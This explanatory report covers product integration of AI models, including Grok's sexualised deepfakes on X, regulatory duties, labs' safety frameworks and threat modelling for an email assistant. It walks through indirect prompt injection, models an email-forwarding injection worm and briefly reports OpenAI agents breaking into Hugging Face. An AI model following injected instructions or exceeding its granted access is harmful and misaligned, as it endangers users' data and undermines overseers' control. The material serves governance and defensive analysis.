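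It is harder to say where a related system ends. A reasonable test would be whether people can use the model from inside the platform, or whether its output goes directly into the platform's posts. Grok's account on X meets both conditions. Private use of Grok's website meets neither, although X would still have to consider pictures people made there and posted on X.

A separate chatbot can also get its own DSA duties if enough people use it. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. A new standalone service would have to grow before the strictest rules applied to it, but those rules already apply to X when it adds a feature.

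### The British duty to reassess

The UK's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, and to update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. The communications regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened an investigation on 12 January. The investigation covers whether X reassessed its risks before making significant changes, took appropriate steps to keep users from seeing illegal content, and removed it quickly.

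"Significant" seems a lower bar than "critical", so a company might have to reassess a feature in Britain even if it judged that the DSA did not require a special report. Neither threshold would lead to a review if the company treated a new image feature as a minor update to an existing chatbot.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped pursuing X's duties to protect children for the time being, without making a finding on them.

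Ofcom's case still covers the duty to assess illegal content, including after significant changes. As of October, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence and give X a chance to respond. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

British law treats the separate Grok service differently. In February Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the person can share it with the chatbot's other users. Even for pornographic pictures,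 the rules Ofcom was considering for xAI concern age checks for viewers and do not cover whether the people pictured consented.

Other laws fill part of the gap. On 3 February the ICO opened an investigation of X and xAI, covering both Grok's development and its deployment. On 6 February it became illegal in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The person making the request commits an offence even if nobody else sees the picture.

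### The EU ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. One covers realistic fake pictures, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict them in a sexual act, unless that person has explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

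The EU ban covers more than apps advertised for undressing people. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection. A general image editor such as Grok therefore needs safeguards whether people use it on X or through its own app. The Online Safety Act still treats these two cases differently.

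Many of the pictures from January might still fall outside the ban, because it refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted people in swimwear. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that may clarify the boundary, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The DSA can still matter for pictures outside the ban, because it requires a platform to consider gender-based violence and mental harm as well as illegal content.

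Enforcement against small websites has started badly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban should be easier to enforce against a large social network, which has a known owner and more to lose. Vergnolle nevertheless questions whether Europe needed another rule before it had fully used the DSA.

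### Harm on X and harm through the Grok app

The January 2026 restrictions allow a useful comparison because they applied to Grok on X but not to its separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

| | Grok on X in early January | Separate Grok app or website |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Often already on X | The user has to supply it |
| Request | A click or a public reply | A prompt in a service the user chose to open |
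| First audience | Anyone on X | The user |
| The victim | May see it in her own replies | May never find out |
| Restrictions of 8–14 January | Applied | Did not apply |

Researchers could estimate the number of pictures on X because Grok posted them publicly, but nobody has published a comparable count for the app. The evidence therefore cannot show that people made more abusive pictures on X than in the app. X did, however, give such pictures a public audience on an unusual scale. Grok posted more than a million sexualised images of women there in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although videos and still images are not equivalent.

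A private picture can still do serious damage. Harrison Dupré describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, which alleges that abusers used Grok to turn school yearbook and homecoming photographs into illegal sexual images of one of them, and that the images then spread online. The photographs did not have to come from a social network. Grok's own service is not purely private either. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Grok platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes.

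X also had a problem with sexual deepfakes before anyone counted Grok's share of it. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that AI-made sexual images on the network extend well beyond Grok. Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, says that X blocked its research on the subject. Some of the abuse would have reached X even if Grok had existed only as a separate app, so the marginal risk of the integration is the additional abuse it caused.

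The addition was probably large. The number of Grok images on X rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's posts and fell when X began to charge for the feature. Many people were apparently willing to request images when it was free, easy and visible, but not when it took a little more effort or money. Some of them may have moved to the app, where nobody counted their requests.

xAI could settle much of this with its own logs. It could compare requests to undress people in the app before and after 14 January with the fall in such requests on X. If the app gained nearly as many as X lost, the restrictions mostly moved the abuse out of public view. A much smaller rise would mean that most of the abuse had depended on the social network.

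## What the labs' safety frameworks require when a model enters a product

The DSA requires a platform to assess a new function that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks, regardless of what the underlying model can do. The labs that build the most capable models also have safety frameworks, which are their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. These frameworks focus mostly on the model's abilities. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab has to test further or add safeguards. A common threshold covers models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

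The harms from My AI, AI Overviews, Copilot and Grok were far below the level these policies address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers dangers such as threats to human existence. A lab can therefore follow its framework fully and still release an assistant that leaks a company's mail. The labs chose that limit deliberately and leave lesser harms to other reviews. It would be more worrying if a product could make a model that the lab considers safe cause severe harm, and the framework did not require anyone to check.

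### Google looks hardest at the first release

Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A frontier model is one whose general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for speeding up or automating AI research. Google's testers estimate how close the model is to each threshold. Some lower thresholds cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

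Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such changes when it finishes a further round of training. Building the model into a product doesn't start this process, because it involves no new training and doesn't change the model's test scores.

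Google defines external deployment as releasing a model to anyone outside the company. It may let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the full assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. After the general release, the definition applies equally to a chat app and a mail service.

If a model has reached a threshold, Google estimates the residual risk. One factor it may consider is the scope of the deployment, since a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. A model below every threshold gets no such estimate. Google considers it acceptable for further deployment, regardless of the number of users, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe or significant harm.

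Judging risk by testing the model makes sense for weapons, but less for manipulation. A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. The amount of harm depends on how many people the model talks to, but a test of the model measures only how much it shifts their opinions. A slight shift among the 2 billion people who see AI Overviews could matter more than a large shift among 10,000 users of a debating app. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says many manipulation risks are best handled at the system level, for example by monitoring after launch, instead of by testing the model beforehand.

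Google has a category of high-risk internal deployments, defined by what employees use a model for, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The same model could help another department write meeting notes without falling into that category. Google has no equivalent category for customers' uses.

### Anthropic has one threshold about reliance and access

Anthropic's early frameworks required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do,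 and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Its policy does not define "publicly deployed". It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. Putting a model in a new product does not trigger an extra analysis, and neither does a jump in the number of users.

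The thresholds also concern how a model is used. Anthropic titles the list "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for pursuing goals independently and for subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on where people deploy the model rather than on the model itself, so the same model could cross this threshold in one organisation and stay below it in another.

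The entry is still much narrower than everyday over-reliance. It covers only systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later to systems used in governments and other high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers (known misalignment, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts). An office assistant with access to a ministry's files would be a harder case for that judgment than a chatbot.

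Anthropic also requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to check major contracts such as deployment partnerships against it. Anthropic has no social network or office suite of its own, so its models reach host products mainly through other companies, and a contract review could catch a risky integration before launch. However, the officer only has to check that the contract is consistent with the policy, which contains little about products and doesn't list what to ask about the partner's product.

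Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Such a pause also applies to models, and would not in itself stop a company from building an existing Claude model into another product.

### OpenAI assesses deployments as well as models

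OpenAI uses a broader trigger. Its Preparedness Framework applies when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Covered deployments include a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or adding "significant new features". The change counts if it makes the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

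OpenAI also judges safeguards separately for each deployment. Its staff identify the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one with a safeguard. Some of the arguments they can use to show that the safeguards are sufficient depend almost entirely on the product. For example, they might argue that the model cannot cause harm because its permissions leave it no way to act, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. Either argument might work for a research preview, but both would fail if the model were connected to a public mail service and allowed to send messages.

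OpenAI's requirements apply only to the areas of risk it tracks. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, severe, measurable through capability tests, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A billion small errors spread over a year would probably fail several of these criteria. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, partly because it considers many of the problems societal. It now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

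In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The newer policy sets a lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also contains the most direct reference to integration in the three labs' policies. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will do a new risk assessment and update its report on the model if its grounds for accepting the risk have been materially undermined. One example is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The example covers only OpenAI's own systems, so an integration into another company's product would require a new assessment only if it materially undermined those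 grounds.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would better reflect future models "and the environments in which they operate". Those environments could include host products, but the announcement mostly concerns the computers on which OpenAI trains and tests its models, and it followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The 2025 version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

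The measures OpenAI took in its own research already depend on what a model can access. After the break-in, it paused research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later required extra monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, and estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI evidently thinks a model is more dangerous with tools than without them. A trigger for products could follow the same reasoning.

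| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | The first external release, or a materially more capable version | The regular reporting date, or a significantly more capable release | A new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold and lacks adequate existing safeguards |
| Meaning of deployment | Release of a model outside the company | Not defined | Not defined, but includes changed conditions for an existing model |
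| Number and kind of users | Can affect residual risk at a threshold | Reliance counts in one threshold | Can affect whether safeguards are enough |
| Data and permissions | Mainly considered for risky internal uses | Access counts in one threshold | Can affect whether safeguards are enough |

### An unchanged model in a billion mailboxes

Suppose a lab released a model three months ago through a chat app and an API. A mail service with a billion users now adds the model without further training. In the mail service, the model can search a user's mailbox, read new messages and send replies. It therefore has access to private data and strangers' text, and a way to send data out, the three conditions that made Copilot vulnerable.

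Under Google's framework, the requirements for a product launch depend on whether the model has reached a threshold. If it hasn't, no clause clearly requires a new assessment, because the mail service is not the model's first external deployment and the model is no more capable than before. If it has reached a misuse threshold, Google has already assessed the residual risk, perhaps assuming a smaller audience. The framework allows external deployments only after an internal body accepts the residual risk. A cautious reader could treat the mail launch as a separate deployment that needs its own decision, but the decision Google made when it released the model three months ago could also cover it. The second reading has slightly better support, because the definition of external deployment refers to releasing models and never mentions products.

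Anthropic's policy would not require an extra analysis for the launch, since the model is no more capable than the one Anthropic has already analysed. If another company owned the mail service, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to review a major contract with that company. The next Risk Report would also have to cover the model, but that report might appear months after the launch. A billion mailboxes are sensitive assets, and some of their owners would come to rely on the assistant, but the threshold on reliance would apply only if the model were also capable enough of subterfuge and its sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

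OpenAI's framework gives the strongest grounds for a new assessment. Access to a mailbox is a significant new feature. If the model had already reached the "High" level for cyberattacks, its safeguards report would have to describe how someone could cause severe harm in that deployment. A report written for a chat app would probably not mention the risk that an email could take over the assistant and make it attack other people. The old report would then no longer be reasonably applicable, and OpenAI would have to assess the new deployment. But if the model were well below "High", adding it to the mail service would be unlikely to raise it to that level, and the launch would probably be outside the framework. OpenAI's EU commitment could still apply if the integration materially increased a systemic risk.

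None of the three main frameworks clearly requires a new assessment when a model below the thresholds enters a product. Google would at least check whether the model had become more capable if it trained the model a little further to write politer emails, but not if it gave the unchanged model access to everyone's correspondence.

### When reach can make the harm severe

An attack that spreads from one mailbox to another shows why this gap could matter. Imagine an email with hidden instructions that tell the assistant to forward the message to the user's contacts. If the assistant can send mail without approval, the average number of new mailboxes that each affected mailbox infects is

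R = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of contacts who receive the message and *p* is the chance that a recipient's assistant obeys it. Suppose *k* is 50. If *p* is 1%, then R is 0.5 and the attack soon dies out, after affecting about two mailboxes on average. If *p* is 3%, R is 1.5, and each round affects half as many mailboxes again as the one before. Starting from one mailbox, the 34th round alone would reach about a million, ignoring overlap between contact lists.

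The figures are invented, and a mail company could stop such an attack by blocking the message. In a chat app that cannot send mail, *k* is zero. A test of the model on its own could therefore measure *p* quite accurately, and 3% might look like a good result, without showing whether the attack would spread. The attacker needs only a model that sometimes follows the wrong instructions, not one that can find new security flaws or plan a campaign. The cyber thresholds in the three frameworks concern what a model can help an attacker achieve, so none of them measures that weakness directly.

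Most attacks of this kind would still cause less harm than the labs define as severe. The example shows only that the scale of harm depends less on a model's capability when the model is an assistant with network access than when it helps someone make a weapon.

### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. If the use changes, engineers have to check whether the argument still holds.

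Google requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its main thresholds. A safety case for misuse may rely on the scope of the deployment, the strength of the safeguards, past incidents and what other public models can do. Suppose Google's case relied on the model being released only to 5,000 vetted businesses. Adding the model to a public mail service would make that premise false, even if every test still gave the same result. Google commits to reviewing material updates to a safety case internally, but says these updates may result from monitoring after release. It would be safer to check the premises whenever a product team proposes a new use.

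OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposes guidelines for them in training. It also says the company is working on a framework to codify the practices. Starting with training makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, but training happens before anyone decides which products will use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats external deployment as a separate stage, with its own protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

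OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a useful idea for that later stage. When OpenAI records why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, it also lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the model in the mail example, the list could include permission to send messages without approval, or access to text from strangers. A product manager could then compare a planned feature with the list without judging whether the feature was "significant".

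### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

At Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, the models and large host products have had the same owner, so the companies could assess the two together without negotiating with a partner. The frameworks they published in 2025 still focused on models and severe risks.

Of the labs' frameworks, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to covering the product as well as the model. Microsoft checks its most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities before deployment and at least every six months, partly because new tools can make an existing model more capable. If a model needs closer study, Microsoft also considers safeguards in the surrounding system and social factors that affect whether harm occurs. Adding a model to another product does not by itself start this process.

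Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* provides for evaluations before the company deploys a new frontier model and before major updates that could meaningfully improve the model's underlying capabilities. Adding an unchanged model to a shopping app would not meet the second condition. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and tests whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. This approach considers how an attack would unfold, but the word "uniquely" excludes most harms in a messaging app, because people can usually cause them in other ways.

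xAI's *Risk Management Framework* covered malicious use and loss of control. One of its targets was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. A model could meet that target perfectly and still undress strangers in photographs on request. The framework was designed for other dangers, so its existence says little about how carefully xAI assessed the image editor on X.

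### Reviews for lesser harms

The labs have other processes for harms such as bad medical advice, privacy breaches and abuse of other users. Google refers to a wider set of safety practices and to legal, compliance and safety reviews. Anthropic mentions its usage policy and research on societal effects. These processes are more likely than the frameworks to catch the problems in the four product cases, but the labs publish much less about how the processes work and what they find.

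Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 requires product teams to complete an impact assessment and to update it at least once a year, when they add a new intended use, and before a new stage of release. Adding a model to a mail program would trigger this requirement even if the model had not changed. Microsoft has published more than most labs, including the standard, a blank assessment form, and notes on the intended uses and limits of some products. It does not routinely publish completed assessments, so outsiders cannot see whether the Copilot team considered an attack like EchoLeak, or how serious it thought the risk was.

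Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC legally requires it to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product. An independent assessor receives regular reports, and the FTC can ask for them, but the public doesn't see them. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Automation might work well for routine changes, but it's less suited to an unfamiliar combination of a model and a social network, because past reviews contain few similar cases.

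An internal review can also approve something harmful. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot guidelines, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines. The company confirmed that they were genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A rule requiring more reviews would not have prevented this, because the reviewers had considered how the chatbots would behave with children and reached an indefensible answer.

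Much of the public evidence on launch reviews appears only after something has gone wrong. The ICO described Snap's five assessments because it had investigated the company, and Google explained its testing of AI Overviews only after users had mocked the results. This makes companies hard to compare, because one that does good reviews and avoids failures leaves less evidence than one that has to explain a failure. OpenAI and other labs do publish system cards, which report a model's tests and safeguards. Some of these give separate results for each surface where people use the model, such as a browser or a coding tool.

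### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign.

The chapter covers models and not the systems built from them, but a company's assessment of a model should still consider the software into which the model may be integrated, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. The possible sources of risk include the model's access to tools, the degree of human oversight, and the number of end users. End users include people who use a system that contains the model, so if it is added to an email service with a billion users, they count even if they never visit the lab's website.

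The code also requires a company to update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the systemic risks have been materially undermined. One example is a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems, which explains the similar wording in OpenAI's policy. This trigger suits the mail service better than a test of whether the model has become more capable. But such a change doesn't automatically require an update, because the lab first has to judge that it affects the reasons for accepting a systemic risk. A leak of one company's files would probably not count as a systemic risk, but an attack that could spread through a billion mailboxes might.

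A lab can apply this rule more easily to its own products than to a customer's. It may know that a mail company has bought access to its model, but not which folders the assistant can read or whether users approve each message. The AI Act requires the model's provider to give technical information to companies that build on the model, but the lab also needs information from them. A contract could require customers to tell the lab before giving the model new permissions, which would make Anthropic's review of deployment partnerships more useful.

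### Should capability start the assessment?

The best argument for capability triggers is that the worst kinds of misuse require a capable model. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, giving it to a billion more users won't change that. Testing the model once, before its first release, can rule out that danger in every later product. Capability tests are also harder to avoid than a requirement that depends on whether a feature is significant. Snap's risk ratings and X's treatment of Grok show how much can depend on a company's own description of its product.

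Even a dangerous model may add little risk in a new product if people can already use it elsewhere. A terrorist who can use the model in the lab's chat app gains almost nothing when a mail program adds it too. The labs apply similar reasoning to other developers' models. Google considers whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case, but only if it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and finds that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of comparison, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report.

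There is also a practical argument against requiring a full assessment for every product change. Large companies change their products constantly, and few people know how to test whether a model could help with a weapon, so those experts would spend most of their time on harmless changes. OpenAI expects that most deployments can largely reuse existing safeguards, which seems right for the risks it tracks.

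The argument about availability assumes that the new product's safeguards are at least as good as those in existing products. People who want dangerous help will choose the easiest way to get it. Suppose the lab's chat app uses a separate filter to block requests about weapons and bans people who keep trying. If the mail service leaves out the filter, or can't inspect conversations because it encrypts them, it offers an easier route to the same capability. So even a lab that cares only about catastrophic misuse has a reason to check each integration, though it could check only whether the safeguards work there.

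Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in "AI safety is not a model property". They argue that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, because the harmful part of a request is often not in its text, as in their phishing example. They also want testers to give society early warning of what attackers can do, and think outside groups should lead this testing because developers have mixed incentives. On this view, a lab that finds its model below a threshold has learned much more about the model than about whether a mail service that uses it is safe.

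Capability thresholds are still useful despite this objection, because detailed help with making a weapon is dangerous in almost any product. The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use any product that provides them, but someone who wants to read another person's mail needs access to that mailbox, which an equally capable chatbot elsewhere doesn't have. Similarly, someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her own followers on X needs a way to reach them there. For attackers who need this kind of access, the marginal risk of the integration can be large even if the model can do nothing that existing models can't.

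Labs could keep their capability thresholds and add a short check for existing models. It would apply when a product gives a model new private data, lets it read strangers' text, allows it to act without approval, or brings it to far more people. For a model well below the weapons thresholds, the check could skip weapons and focus on what the new access makes possible. OpenAI could do this with little change to its wording, since its framework already covers changed conditions of deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group can decide whether a mail assistant counts as such a change, but someone on the product team first has to recognise that it might.

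## Analysing the combination before it is built

A product team can use two methods to work out what could go wrong with a new use of an existing model. Both work from a design, so the team can use them before it has written any code. Data-flow threat modelling, from computer security, mostly finds attacks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from safety engineering, can also find accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

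For example, the owner of a mail client that people use at work might want to add an assistant that can search the mailbox, summarise a conversation, draft a reply, and send it once the user presses "Approve". The assistant would use another company's model.

### Drawing the data flows

The analysis begins with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which deals with applications that contain language models, lists the four kinds of item that all such diagrams share. In the mail client they are:

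- external entities: the user, and the outsiders who send and receive mail;
- processes: the software that assembles the prompt, the model, and the sending function;
- data stores: the mailbox, the contact list and the log;
- data flows: the arrows that connect all of these.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. One is between the internet and the mailbox, and another is between the mail company and the model's supplier. A third, easier to miss, is where the software assembles the prompt, because it puts a stranger's email into the same text as the user's request. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls this step "a first-class security boundary" and warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components, where nobody has made the controls explicit.

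Next, the team goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. For the mail assistant, the results might include these:

| Threat | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | A summary gives the finance director's name but omits the strange address the email came from |
| Tampering (altering data) | An outsider's email changes the bank details in a draft |
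| Repudiation (denying an action) | The log shows that the user's account sent a message, but not who wrote it |
| Information disclosure | A draft to one client quotes another client's email |
| Denial of service | Huge attachments use up the assistant's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger who can only deliver mail gets the assistant to send mail as the user |

Forged senders are an old problem, but the assistant makes them harder to spot if it hides the address. The last row is indirect prompt injection, the attack behind EchoLeak. The gap in the log is probably the easiest problem to fix before launch. If it were fixed only afterwards, the company would be unable to reconstruct who wrote the messages already sent.

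AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* recommends starting with how much freedom the model will have. That is good advice here, because limiting the assistant to drafting would remove most of the danger in the last row.

### Adapting the checklist to generative AI

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but widens their meaning, so that tampering includes contaminating training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking. It also has analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. The label suits the mail assistant, because nobody can guarantee that its model will resist injected instructions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. An experienced analyst could find the same threats with either method, but a beginner is less likely to miss attacks on agents if they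 have their own category.

The severity of a threat also depends on the product. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored the threat of wasting a model's tokens higher in one scenario than in its general list. The attacker needed high privileges in the general case but none in the scenario. Anyone can send an email, so the mail company shouldn't simply copy severity scores from the model supplier's assessment.

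STRIDE covers privacy mainly as disclosure to the wrong person. LINDDUN, a similar method for privacy, has seven types of threat, including linking separate facts about someone and leaving people unaware of what happens to their data. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) adapts LINDDUN to generative AI, using a literature review and a human resources chatbot. Three researchers analysed the chatbot, and two industry practitioners reviewed the threats they found. The new version adds 100 examples and changes three of the seven types. The team then applied it to an assistant made of several AI agents. In the mail client, this approach could reveal that the assistant might infer a colleague's illness from several harmless emails, even if it showed the result only to someone entitled to read them all.

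In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on a working system similar to the mail example. The system reads customers' emails and produces market reports for them. It has 27 data flows and ten processes, three of which use a language model. The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Foundation's list of ten security risks for language-model applications, one of which did not apply to this system.

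All three methods found leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data, and attacks that overload the system. Two of them found prompt injection. None found the other five applicable risks:

- weaknesses in third-party components;
- unsafe handling of the model's output;
- too much freedom for the model to act;
- leaks of the system's own instructions;
- misinformation.

The study covers only one system. The researchers left a cell blank when a match was unclear, so the methods may have done slightly better than the results suggest. Seven members of the development team also rated the methods, after reading a report rather than using them. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The team members gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding threats that involve people as well as technology.

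The methods were good at finding bad input data but poor at finding what happens when people believe bad output. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose adding over-reliance to the system model by recording where a flawed output could go and who has to check it.

### A wrong price

Suppose a customer asks a sales manager for the price of 400 chairs. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds a price of £48 per chair in an email from March, and misses a later email that raised it to £58. It drafts a polite reply quoting £48. The manager has approved hundreds of good drafts, so she approves this one without reading it. The sending function delivers it to the right customer, exactly as approved. If her company honours the price, it loses £4,000.

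The STRIDE table has no row for this, because nobody forged, altered or stole anything. The sending function worked correctly. The model made a mistake, but its designers expected some mistakes and added the approval step to catch them. The approval step also worked, in that nothing went out until the manager pressed the button.

Engineers have seen many accidents in which each part worked as designed but the combination failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars one day brought ferries in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car on a ferry does. Tow trucks had to remove the cars.

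### STPA, step by step

STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for ways people and software could fail to keep the whole system out of a dangerous state, even if no component breaks. The method has four steps.

A loss occurs when the people involved lose something that matters to them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, identify losses by listing everyone affected, including people who never use the product, and asking what each of them values. For the mail assistant, the losses include money, confidential information and customers' trust.

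A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Three hazards are enough here:

- H1: a message commits the user to something she does not intend;
- H2: a message gives information to someone who should not have it;
- H3: a necessary message does not go out in time.

The list leaves out "the model makes something up" because that is a possible cause inside one component. A team that started with that cause would probably focus on the model and overlook other ways the product could send a wrong price. Each hazard can be reversed to give a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that messages must commit the user only to what she intends.

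**The control structure.** The team draws a second diagram, in which arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. The product team is at the top because it designs the screen and chooses the default settings. Below it are the manager, the assistant and the sending function. Drafts and customers' replies go up to the manager, and usage statistics to the product team.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains that Google's reliability engineers wanted more than data-flow diagrams because these don't show what each part is responsible for, or whether an interaction that is safe in one context is unsafe in another. In the mail client, the control diagram shows that the manager is responsible for stopping wrong prices but gets no feedback about where a price came from.

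It can also be unclear who is in control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, note that a medical warning system meant to advise doctors in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. Similarly, if the manager approves everything out of habit, the assistant in effect controls what she sends, even though no rule requires her to approve it.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. The team goes through them for each command, here the manager's approval:

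| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
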